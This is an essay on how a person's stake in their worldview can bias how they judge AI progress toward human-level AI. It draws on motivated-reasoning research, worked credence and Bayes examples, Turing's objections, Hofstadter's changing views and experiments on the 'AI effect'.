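# Would human-level AI undermine your worldview, and how to judge AI progress fairly

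## The question, its terms and where AI stands

Human-level AI means a general-purpose system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can. Many people call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions of AGI differ. By December 2026 no system had reached that level, but AI had come close enough in some fields, especially mathematics and programming, that people disagree sharply about how far it still has to go. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they have stakes in the answer, which can bias how they interpret test results. Some hold beliefs about the mind, human worth or the future that human-level AI would contradict, while others have hopes, reputations or money that depend on its arriving soon.

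A worldview is a person's connected beliefs about what minds are, what makes people matter and where history is going. Because these beliefs are connected, undermining one can unsettle others. For example, a mathematician who thinks that only a human mind can have a deep mathematical idea may also think that such ideas help to make a human life worth living, and may have chosen a career because of both beliefs. A machine that had deep ideas would contradict the first belief, and would also unsettle the mathematician's views about what makes life worth living and the reasons for that career.

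Whether human-level AI would contradict a person's beliefs is a separate question from whether their stake in the answer distorts their view of the evidence. The first depends on what they believe, and anyone can work on it without knowing the latest models. Someone who holds that people have souls and machines do not may find no conflict at all, since a system could do an accountant's whole job without having a soul. The second is a question of psychology, about how the person searches for, weighs and remembers evidence. A person may have a great deal to lose and still follow the evidence, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did in public. Someone whose view is distorted can also be right, as when an investor who overrates every new model turns out to have the correct date for human-level AI. A person's stake is therefore a reason to check their reasoning, but it doesn't prove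 them wrong.

Distorted thinking seldom leads people to deny a claim outright, so it helps to express beliefs as numbers, which show smaller shifts. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that human-level AI will exist by 2030 thinks it less likely than not, but wouldn't be astonished to see it. If a wish moves that credence to 0.1 or 0.6, it seriously harms any plan based on the number, and the person may still feel open-minded.

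### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. The proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had matched the theorem in the code to that statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude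 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four more machine checks, which found no errors and also cover a more general form of the hypothesis. As recently as August, Anthropic had described an attempt by Claude on the same problem that produced a different new result but left the hypothesis unresolved.

In software, AI capability is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series. Early in 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR added much longer tasks in November. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*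 that recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These estimates are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the test suite had few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long those took people instead of measuring it. In the full title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

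Leading models still guess when they do not know a fact, and a wrong guess can read just like a correct answer. They also do worse on tasks where success cannot be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Inside the company, its agents complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's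 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

All this makes the question more pressing than it was when human-level AI was a topic for seminars. People could then hold beliefs about it that no evidence could test. Now new evidence arrives monthly, and it concerns things people care about. The mathematician Kit Yates compares the news about the Riemann hypothesis to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, adds that mathematicians have traditionally been valued for producing new mathematics, which AI may soon supply in bulk.

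The evidence is also mixed. Within two days in November, a reader could find the Riemann proof, METR's rising curve, the useless AI-designed evaluations and the 75% failure rate. This gave fresh material both to people who wanted to believe that machines were about to overtake humans and to those who wanted to believe they never would. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that what people want to believe seems to affect their reasoning most when information is ambiguous, and that the effect is probably stronger the more central the threatened belief is to a person's identity.

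### How a wish gets into reasoning

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence. The classic account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda counted both as motives that shape reasoning, but most later writers use the term only for cases where a directional goal dominates.

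Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, subjects who expected to justify their judgements to others considered more alternatives when they described a stranger, predicted the stranger's answers to further questions more accurately, and were less overconfident. In related studies, this expectation reduced bias only if it came before the subjects saw the information.

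People with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, cannot simply choose to believe it. On Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". As they build that case, their wish affects which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem to apply and which comparisons look natural. Each piece of the case may be sound, so they have no sense of having cheated.

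An experiment by Klein and Kunda shows both the bias and its limit. Subjects expected to play a history trivia game either with or against a man who had just got a perfect score on sample questions. Prospective opponents rated him as less good at history than prospective partners did. They justified this by rating the average student as better at the game and giving luck a larger part in it. Yet they still rated him above average, because they had to account for his perfect score. Someone who would rather a machine had not passed a test can likewise raise the human standard it is compared with or credit luck.

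One fair objection is that such people might just have started with different beliefs. Critics in the 1970s had used this objection against most of the earlier research, and Kunda tried to meet it in one of her own studies. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Consumption made no such difference among men, who presumably held much the same prior beliefs about caffeine. The extra doubt appeared among the people the claim threatened, which is good evidence for a motive but not quite proof, because nobody had randomly assigned the women's caffeine consumption.

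Thomas Gilovich, another psychologist, described the mechanism in a way that makes it easier to notice in oneself. When people want to believe a claim, they tend to ask "Can I believe this?", and they can find some support for nearly anything. When they don't want to believe it, they ask "Must I believe this?", and the evidence is hardly ever strong enough to force a yes. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested the idea with a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. They told 44 students whether they scored high or low on a scale of emotional volatility. The students then considered the hypothesis that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with low volatility (for other students, high volatility) had died early. Each of four cards represented one of the men, with his volatility on one side and whether he died early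 or late on the other. The students had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis. People usually miss the card showing a late death, which is needed because that man could refute the hypothesis.

When the hypothesis implied an early death for people like themselves, 46% of the students solved the puzzle, compared with only 10% when it concerned the other personality type. The sample was small, but the threatened students reasoned much better. "Must I believe this?" is the right question to ask of a claim, but asking it only of claims on one side leads to bias. A person who examines every AI success for flaws but accepts every AI failure without checking may end up with a badly lopsided picture, even if each criticism is valid. An enthusiast who explains away each failure and takes each success at face value ends up with the opposite bias.

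Wanting to be accurate doesn't remove the danger either. Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal might even strengthen a directional one, because people who try harder can build better justifications, though in 1990 nobody had properly tested this. Later results are mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which incentives for accuracy reduced the bias somewhat, and others in which people with stronger reasoning skills used those skills to defend what they already thought.

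### A low starting credence is not a bias

Doubt about an AI result can come from experience rather than from a threatened worldview. A prior is the credence a person gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it, and experience can justify a low one. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A mathematician who read Alpöge's announcement on 20 November and thought "probably not" was using that record sensibly, whatever they felt about AI.

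Suppose two number theorists read the announcement that afternoon. The elder has watched such claims collapse for thirty years and starts with a credence of 0.001. The younger has used Claude for her own research all autumn and starts at 0.05. They agree completely about the evidence: an announcement like this one, from a serious author with code attached, is fifty times as likely if the proof is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior with new evidence, the elder should now be at about 0.05 and the younger at about 0.72. One goes home doubtful and the other excited, and neither has let a wish do any work. (The numbers are invented, but the gap they produce is typical.)

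The certification arrives the next day. A false proof would hardly ever pass all those checks, so both should end the day with a probability close to 1. If the elder is still at 0.05, the history of failed claims no longer explains it, because evidence this strong should outweigh that history. It is then reasonable to ask whether the doubt comes from a wish, since people who doubt for that reason tend to respond to strong evidence with a new objection.

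Evidence about AI progress as a whole is rarely so decisive, so sincere people can disagree for longer. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts METR's rising time horizons among the plausible grounds for expecting superhuman AI within years. He still doubts that forecast, partly because one should expect the largest and fastest transformation in history not to happen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that METR's benchmark predicts performance on ordinary work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's figures reach 33 times those supported by OpenAI's internal data. Someone with no stake in the answer could hold either doubt.

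An observer cannot tell from a conclusion alone whether someone is biased. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, a study of how AI systems analyse data, Yang (2026) points out that an honest analyst with a strong prior and a partisan looking for support may reach the same answer. This is also true of people. The partisan differs in searching longer when the early results are unwelcome, and in changing views about which method is correct depending on the results it gives. When Hutmacher and colleagues looked for studies that measured beliefs and wishes separately, they found evidence that both contribute to biased judgements, often in the same person.

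They also describe a problem that even careful updating doesn't remove. Relying on a prior is rational only if the person formed it rationally. Someone who decided years ago that machines could never think, or that they would soon solve everything, because the belief was comforting, can judge every later result fairly and still hold an estimate biased by that original wish.

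## Finding which of your beliefs human-level AI would contradict

Before people can check whether an old wish shaped their prior, they need to know which of their beliefs human-level AI would contradict. They can find out by writing their beliefs down, ideally before reading more news about AI. The list should cover what they think minds are, what makes people matter, where history is going, and what they are counting on in their own lives. Past reactions to AI news also help. Someone who felt relieved that METR's staff found the AI-designed evaluations useless, or dismayed by the Riemann proof, can ask which belief the news supported or threatened.

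The next step is to ask what each belief implies machines cannot do, and to write the answer precisely enough for a stranger to check. Most beliefs need rewriting to be that precise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people commonly said no machine could do, including learning from experience, doing something really new, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. A stranger could check whether a machine learns from experience, but it is harder to check whether it enjoys strawberries, since it might describe their taste perfectly and feel nothing.

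Words such as "think" and "conscious" cause the most trouble, because people use them both for what a mind does and for what it feels. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) sets aside whether AI models feel anything before arguing that they think. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Someone who writes "machines will never be conscious" should say which kind they mean, because researchers could look for access consciousness in how a system handles information, but nobody has an agreed test for felt experience.

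### Sorting the list

A hypothetical literary translator picks 2035 as her cutoff date and writes down four of her beliefs. Beside each, she writes how likely she thinks it is to be true if human-level AI exists by then, and how likely if it doesn't.

| What she wrote | Credence if human-level AI exists by 2035 | Credence if it does not | Effect of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine will translate a novel as well as the best human translators by 2035 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Probably refutes it |
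| A person's worth does not depend on what they can do | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |
| Doctors will have a cure for my father's disease by 2035 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Makes it likelier |
| I want people to need my work | – | – | May disappoint her |

The line about novels puts a limit on what machines can do, so a good enough machine would refute it. She leaves 0.1 in the first column because human-level AI only has to do *nearly* all skilled cognitive work, and novels might be the exception. The line about worth sets no such limit, so her two credences are equal. Many beliefs about souls and consciousness are like this. Her hope of a cure depends partly on AI arriving soon, so she would have less hope if progress stalled.

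The last line has no credences because it is a wish, and a wish cannot be true or false. If publishers stop paying her, she loses something she values, even though she was never mistaken about anything. Concerns about status, work and a sense of purpose are often wishes too. They usually come with a forecast, such as "publishers will still hire translators in 2035", which should go on a separate line with its own credences.

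### What the credences commit her to

She can't choose these numbers independently of her forecast for AI. Let B be a belief and H the arrival of human-level AI by the chosen date. P(B|H) is the probability of B supposing that H happens. B can come true with H or without it, so its total probability is the sum of the two routes:

P(B) = P(B|H)P(H) + P(B|not H)(1 − P(H))

Suppose the translator's overall credence in her belief about novels is 0.7. Then 0.7 = 0.1 × P(H) + 0.9 × (1 − P(H)), so P(H) must be 0.25. Even if she has never thought about AI forecasts, her credences commit her to a 0.25 probability of human-level AI by 2035. If she says the probability is 0.5, her credences are inconsistent, because that would put her credence in the belief about novels at 0.5. She has to revise at least one of them, and the rule doesn't determine which.

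Her overall credence must also lie between the two conditional ones. If she had insisted on 0.95 for the novels, no value of P(H) would have been consistent with it, because she allows only 0.9 even in a world without human-level AI. For the line about human worth, the rule gives 0.95 whatever P(H) is, so she has no reason to argue about benchmarks in defence of human worth. If she catches herself doing so, she should check whether she really believes 0.95 in both columns.

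Suppose new evidence about AI moves P(H) to 0.8. If the conditional credences hold, her credence in her belief about novels falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The size of the drop depends on the gap between the two columns. Here the gap is 0.8, so each 0.1 she adds to P(H) lowers that credence by 0.08. The same evidence raises her credence in a cure for her father from 0.30 to 0.52. She has stakes on both sides, as I suspect most people do, so she can't assume her bias runs in only one direction.

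If AI progress stalled and P(H) fell to 0.05, her credence in a cure would drop only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.22. Other people have far more to lose if human-level AI comes late. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two of its departments, mentions "super-longevity" as something some people expect from advanced AI. A sixty-year-old with that hope might give reaching 120 a credence of 0.3 if human-level AI exists by 2035 and 0.001 if it doesn't. The same fall in P(H) would cut their overall credence from about 0.08 to under 0.02. A founder who raised money on an early date, or a campaigner who has promised one in public, has a similar reason to dread slow progress.

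The conditional credences stay the same when the evidence is only about how fast AI is advancing, and not about how novels relate to other cognitive work. The translator could therefore avoid lowering her belief by claiming that the news changes her view of that relation. To keep her belief at 0.7 after P(H) has risen to 0.8, she would have to raise P(B|H) from 0.1 to 0.65. She might have a good reason, for instance if the systems closest to human level at office work still wrote lifeless prose. But because she wrote down 0.1 before the news came, she can check whether she has any reason to change it other than disliking the news.

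### When a belief can lower the forecast

Sometimes a belief about the world is a sound reason to conclude that a machine will not work. An engineer can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without seeing the plans, because a vast number of measurements support the laws of thermodynamics, and nobody made those measurements to refute this particular machine.

The translator can reason the same way if she has grounds for her belief that are independent of her feelings about AI. Suppose she starts with even odds on human-level AI, which puts her belief about novels at 0.5 as well. She then reads about blind trials in which readers compared human and machine translations of the same novels, and the human lead had not narrowed in five years. If such results are four times as likely when her belief is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule takes the belief to 0.8 and human-level AI down to 0.26. (Evidence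 about the belief itself also moves the conditional credences, here to about 0.31 and 0.97, so she has to write those down again.)

Suppose instead that there were no trials. She finds the thought of machine-translated novels so depressing that she settles on 0.8 anyway and adjusts her forecast to match. She again arrives at 0.26, and her numbers are just as coherent as before, so coherence can't show whether an inference was wishful. To find that out, she has to check where the 0.8 came from.

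Turing called the wishful version the "Heads in the Sand" objection. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question at all. He expected it to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

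In the same paper, Turing considers an objection from mathematics. Kurt Gödel and others had proved that any one formal system or computing machine is limited in what it can establish, and some people concluded that minds can do what no machine can. Turing replied that nobody had shown minds to be free of similar limits. The objection may well fail for that reason, but it at least has the right kind of grounds, because it starts from theorems that are true whether or not anyone dislikes being overtaken by machines.

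In the essay *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, the writer and programmer James Somers admits that he "sought comfort" in the idea that AI had little to do with real intelligence, and celebrated its failures as if "rooting for the home team". He changed his mind after using AI models for his own programming. He also discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has investments in and partnerships with AI companies, so he now has a stake in AI's success too.

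People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Turing guessed that most claims about what machines could never do came from experience of existing machines, which were clumsy and built for narrow purposes. Generalising from experience is reasonable, but a belief based on machines' past performance isn't a separate reason to expect poor performance next year, and it loses support as machines improve. A person can check for this by crossing out every reason that amounts to "they haven't managed it yet" or "it would be awful" and seeing what remains.

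### Hofstadter's ceilings

Douglas Hofstadter's beliefs are unusually easy to trace because he has stated them in public for more than forty years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds and self-reference, he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence and a temperament, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979, and he considers it refuted by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

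Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's belief that excellent chess requires general intelligence, because it played at that level without being anywhere near human-level AI. The translator allows for a similar result in translation when she leaves a 0.1 chance of superb machine translation in a world without human-level AI. Deep Blue's victory mainly showed that chess was a bad test for human-level AI, so it was poor evidence that such AI was near.

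Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as saying that Deep Blue played very good chess, but "so what?" He thought it revealed nothing about how people play. He may have been retreating from a failed belief, since his own book had tied chess to general intelligence. But the article also says he distanced himself from AI research almost as soon as he entered it, because he wanted programs that would explain thinking, so his lack of interest in raw performance predated Deep Blue's win. Someone who wants to avoid the same suspicion can cross out the failed belief, date it, and write the new one underneath with its own test.

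By 2017 Hofstadter held a similar belief about language. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), he said a computer could not translate literature at a human level without real thinking, because the world is "far too complex". As an example, he described Google Translate turning a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into one about a maid going into the soup. He also said that computing hardware could in principle do anything a brain can, so if a machine translated a novel beautifully, he could keep his belief by granting that the machine thinks. To refute him, a critic would have to show, through some test other than translation, that the machine doesn't think.

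His beliefs about how AI would progress were more open to contradiction. He had pictured machine intelligence slowly approaching human intelligence and levelling off before reaching it. After the victories of Deep Blue and of AlphaGo, a program that beat top players at the board game Go, he wondered whether machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence. "It's not a picture that I like," he told Quartz. He kept his doubt about his earlier view separate from his dislike of the alternative, which makes both easier to judge.

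In an interview released in 2023, Douglas Hofstadter said that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come close to the human mind. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that part of him now expected machines to eclipse humanity in five years, part in twenty, and part had no idea. The belief that machines need centuries (B) can't be true if human-level AI arrives within twenty years (H), so P(B|H) is zero and P(B) can be at most 1 − P(H). Someone who gives H a probability of 0.6 can therefore give B at most 0.4.

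Days after that report, *The Atlantic* published an article by Hofstadter calling it an illusion that machines like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could validly replace human authorship. He called its attempt to write in his voice "a travesty from top to bottom". Most of the apparent conflict with the report disappears when his claims are considered separately. His criticism of GPT-4's writing was a judgement on one model, and he could consistently expect much better ones within five years. His preference for the voice of a living person is partly about who is speaking, which better writing would not change. He also thought a chatbot could not replace that voice in telling truth from falsehood, which does set a testable limit on AI.

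### Souls, worth and consciousness

Belief in souls need not conflict with human-level AI. The "theological objection" that Turing considered holds that machines can't think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. Turing answered that this seemed to limit God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and might do the same for a machine. He added that people had once quoted Scripture against Copernicus. The objection rules out human-level performance only if someone adds that a thing without a soul could not *behave* as if it were thinking.

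René Descartes did add something like that when he wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never vary them to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada (2026) quotes the passage and points out that language models now do this almost indistinguishably from people. Someone can give up Descartes's claim about machines and still believe in souls. But if that claim was part of their reason for believing in souls, their confidence that souls exist should fall somewhat.

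*Antiqua et Nova* contains some claims that human-level AI could contradict and others that it couldn't. The Vatican grounds a person's worth in being created in the image of God, and holds that an unborn child or an unconscious person keeps this dignity. If so, nothing a machine achieves could reduce anyone's worth. The passage on empathy doesn't limit what AI can do either, since the Vatican accepts that AI can simulate empathetic responses and denies only that it can experience empathy. But the Vatican also says that AI has "inherent limitations" because it works within logic and mathematics, and that it "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".

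The word "currently" means that this limit could change. A blind trial could test whether AI replicates moral discernment if that means giving advice that experienced confessors can't tell from good human advice, but not if it means having a conscience. The trial's result wouldn't threaten the beliefs of a Catholic who relies on the teaching about dignity, but one who relies on the limits of machines should write down a credence before seeing it.

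Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented in May 2026, carries more authority than the earlier note, according to Catholic Outlook's commentary of the same name. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) says one speaker considered Christianity's most original contribution to the debate to be the conviction that human beings always transcend their achievements and "any possible technical simulation". Because this conviction covers any "possible" simulation, it is compatible with any level of machine performance.

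Some Hindu and secular thinkers hold comparable views. Swami Sarvapriyananda of the Vedanta Society of New York argued in October 2026 that AI's ability to solve problems doesn't establish that it has subjective experience, drawing on the distinction between mind and consciousness in Vedanta, a Hindu philosophical tradition (EconoTimes, *Swami Sarvapriyananda Says AI Skills Do Not Prove Consciousness*, 2026). The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, without any religious premise, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Neither view limits how well machines could perform.

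Not everyone will write exactly equal numbers for beliefs like these. Someone who treats intelligence as weak evidence of consciousness should give "machines are never conscious" a slightly lower credence if human-level AI arrives. In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) is doubtful of flat assertions that AI is or isn't conscious. He can't work out what they mean, except as shorthand for moral stances such as gloom about the future or scorn for the technology industry. Anyone using a belief as this kind of shorthand should write down the stance itself, and may find that it doesn't depend on any claim about machines.

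Human-level AI could strengthen a religious belief. *AI, the God Machine + the New York Times*, a reply to the columnist Ross Douthat, describes three futures he considers possible. AI might confirm that minds are just computers, it might deepen the mystery of consciousness and give religion new importance, or it might leave most people unsettled, which he thinks is most likely. Two members of one congregation could reasonably write opposite numbers for the same belief, so each person has to sort their own beliefs.

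### Explanation and competition

Some people also believe there are limits to what science will explain. Sripada thinks many educated people are physicalists, meaning they believe the mind is wholly physical, but are almost completely bewildered about how its most important capacities work. He calls this bewilderment mysterianism, and compares it to a teddy bear that tough-minded people still clutch at night. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought science might never explain how people choose a sentence that suits the occasion from endless possibilities. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was equally pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, in which any thought may depend on everything else a person knows.

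A machine that talks and reasons well does not by itself refute Chomsky or Fodor, because their claims were about explanation. Sripada concedes that building something is not the same as understanding it, but argues that researchers can inspect a language model, damage parts of it and retrain it. If models and people have also converged on some of the same principles, explaining the models could make it possible to explain human thought. This convergence is the step most open to doubt. Sripada considers it likely, and points out that models share some human quirks, such as remembering the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones.

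Sripada also suggests that we may lose our awe at the human mind once we understand how it works. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) disagrees in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, arguing that awe can't depend on mystery, since an AI model with nothing metaphysically mysterious about it has just proved the Riemann hypothesis and inspired awe in mathematicians. Neuroskeptic sees the threat as competition, because people may no longer be the most intelligent beings in the universe.

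The example is weaker than it looks. Sripada's mystery is about how a physical thing works, so it isn't metaphysical either, and people still know rather little about how Claude found the proof. An argument that Neuroskeptic drafted but cut as redundant seems to me the better answer, or at least the more direct one.

Explaining how something works can make it less impressive. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, lost its charm once people learned that it mostly repeated their own words with small changes. But when researchers look inside modern models, they find about as much complexity as the behaviour suggests, and Neuroskeptic expects the same of the brain. Someone could understand a mechanism that complex and still be in awe of it.

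On a written list of your beliefs, Sripada's worry and Neuroskeptic's would be separate items. A good theory of reasoning would refute the belief that science will never explain the human mind, even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The idea that people will remain the most intelligent beings is a forecast, which a more capable machine would refute without explaining anything. That forecast often comes from a wish to be first, or at least to be needed, which no evidence can refute.

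Sripada has felt this kind of loss himself. In August 2026 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, on Carroll's podcast, that language models are people's "cognitive cousins", so their successes fit what he already believes. He also talked about his twelve-year-old son, who is good at mathematics. He imagines the boy as a professor, then wonders why anyone would want him when a free system has just solved three Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős). Carroll answered that people adapt to new technology and fill niches they hadn't known existed.

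Carroll's answer is a forecast about work, so evidence can count for or against it. It only partly answers Sripada, who was also asking what would be left for his son. Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. A mathematician can accept that and grieve over it without having been wrong about machines. The risk is that people who can't admit the loss will turn it into a claim about the machine, such as that its proofs contain no real ideas.

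## Recognising when a threatened belief makes you underrate AI

People who dislike what a machine has done usually accept the result but decide that it counts for less than they used to think. The encyclopedia article *AI effect* is named after this shift, in which people stop treating a skill as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it. This happened with chess, speech recognition and interpreting images. The saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" is known as Tesler's theorem. The writer Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that successful AI systems become part of other fields and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

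According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter thinks people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities so that humanity stays distinct. The same article reports that the news media hardly noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in text conversations that it was human. Hofstadter's explanation assumes a motive, but people can also lower their opinion of a task simply because they have learned that it was easier than it looked. How someone's opinion drops gives some clues about which has happened.

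### How a success comes to count for less

Suppose the translator who wrote down her beliefs about novels hears in 2029 that readers in a blind trial preferred a machine's version of a classic novel to one by a translator she admires. She may decide that what matters in translation was always a personal bond between translator and author, not the prose. She can check her new view against her old reviews. If she spent twenty years praising translators for rhythm and tone and never asked how well they knew the author, she adopted this definition after hearing the result. The definition may also rule out translators she never meant to exclude, including the one she admires, whose author died two centuries ago.

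She may instead keep her definition and raise the pass mark, saying that one novel proves little and the machine should translate ten, including one in dialect. Ten novels would be a better test, but she may not have asked for nine more if the machine had lost. If one loss would have convinced her that machines can't translate, she should give one win similar weight.

She may also accept the result and then think mainly about the mistakes. The psychologist Erik Santoro noticed this when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. In Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, he recalls that conversation about such milestones "would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do". The habit is hard to notice in oneself because the mistakes are usually real. One sign is that she can quote the machine's worst sentences but none of its good ones. Another is that she has never counted the errors in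 the human version.

Finally, she may credit the success to a trick, or to the people who ran the machine. Santoro's colleague Benoît Monin kept hearing that each advance was "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation. A real trick has limits, so anyone who thinks a machine used one should be able to name a similar task on which it will fail. Someone who can't has given no reason for dismissing the success beyond the word "just".

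Crediting the humans is sometimes correct, and records can often settle the question. OpenAI's September 2026 proof on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, set off a heated dispute over how much the mathematicians and the AI had each contributed. Drafts and logs are evidence in such a dispute. Alpöge himself says of the work on the Riemann hypothesis that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who still gives him most of the credit should explain why generations of able mathematicians with much of the same knowledge had not succeeded.

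Any of these responses may be right in a given case. Giving one up under questioning and immediately adopting another is a stronger sign that a threatened belief is influencing someone's judgment, because they have kept the conclusion after dropping their reason for it.

### Experiments on the AI effect

Santoro and Monin, then both at Stanford, tested whether hearing about AI changes people's idea of what is human. Their five studies, published in 2023, had 5,111 participants. They began with 20 human attributes. Ten seemed to be shared with AI, such as using language, doing computations and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large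 for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin ran further studies to see whether people were reacting to anything humanlike, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In another study, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

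The researchers had also predicted that people would place less value on the attributes that machines share, as the story about chess would suggest, but Simmons reports that this did not happen. Readers of the AI article rated logic as no less central to human nature than readers of the tree article did. The studies therefore support only one half of the usual account, that people place more value on what machines seem to lack.

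Even the half that held up can be explained without a threat. People who have just read about birds may well rate fur as more essential to being a bat, because the contrast is on their minds, even though birds don't threaten them. Readers of the AI article may likewise have understood "essential to being human" partly as "what sets humans apart", which would make their higher ratings a sensible answer to the question.

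The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Santoro and Monin tested people in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, as they point out in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by news of an advance.

A newer preprint, *Moving the Goal Posts*, comes closer to showing people redefining an ability. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers filed in advance), some participants judged an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others judged only human-made sculptures. When rating the human-made sculpture, those who had seen the AI-made one gave more weight to criteria that hardly apply to AI. Comments in Reddit's art forums and reviews on Artnet, an art website, shifted in the same direction after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This online evidence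 is weaker than the experiment, because much else changed in the art world over the same period.

People can change what they admire without misjudging a machine. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), calculators made perfect arithmetic easy to get, so people came to value it less as a sign of intelligence and it became less common in intelligence tests. Spellcheckers and search engines may be having the same effect on spelling and general knowledge. Nobody underrates calculators as a result. The translator can likewise decide that she cares more about an author's bond with a translator than about flawless prose, as long as she doesn't deny that the machine's prose is flawless.

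### What an AI label changes

In label experiments, researchers can show everyone the same picture or text and vary only what they say about who made it. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the label.

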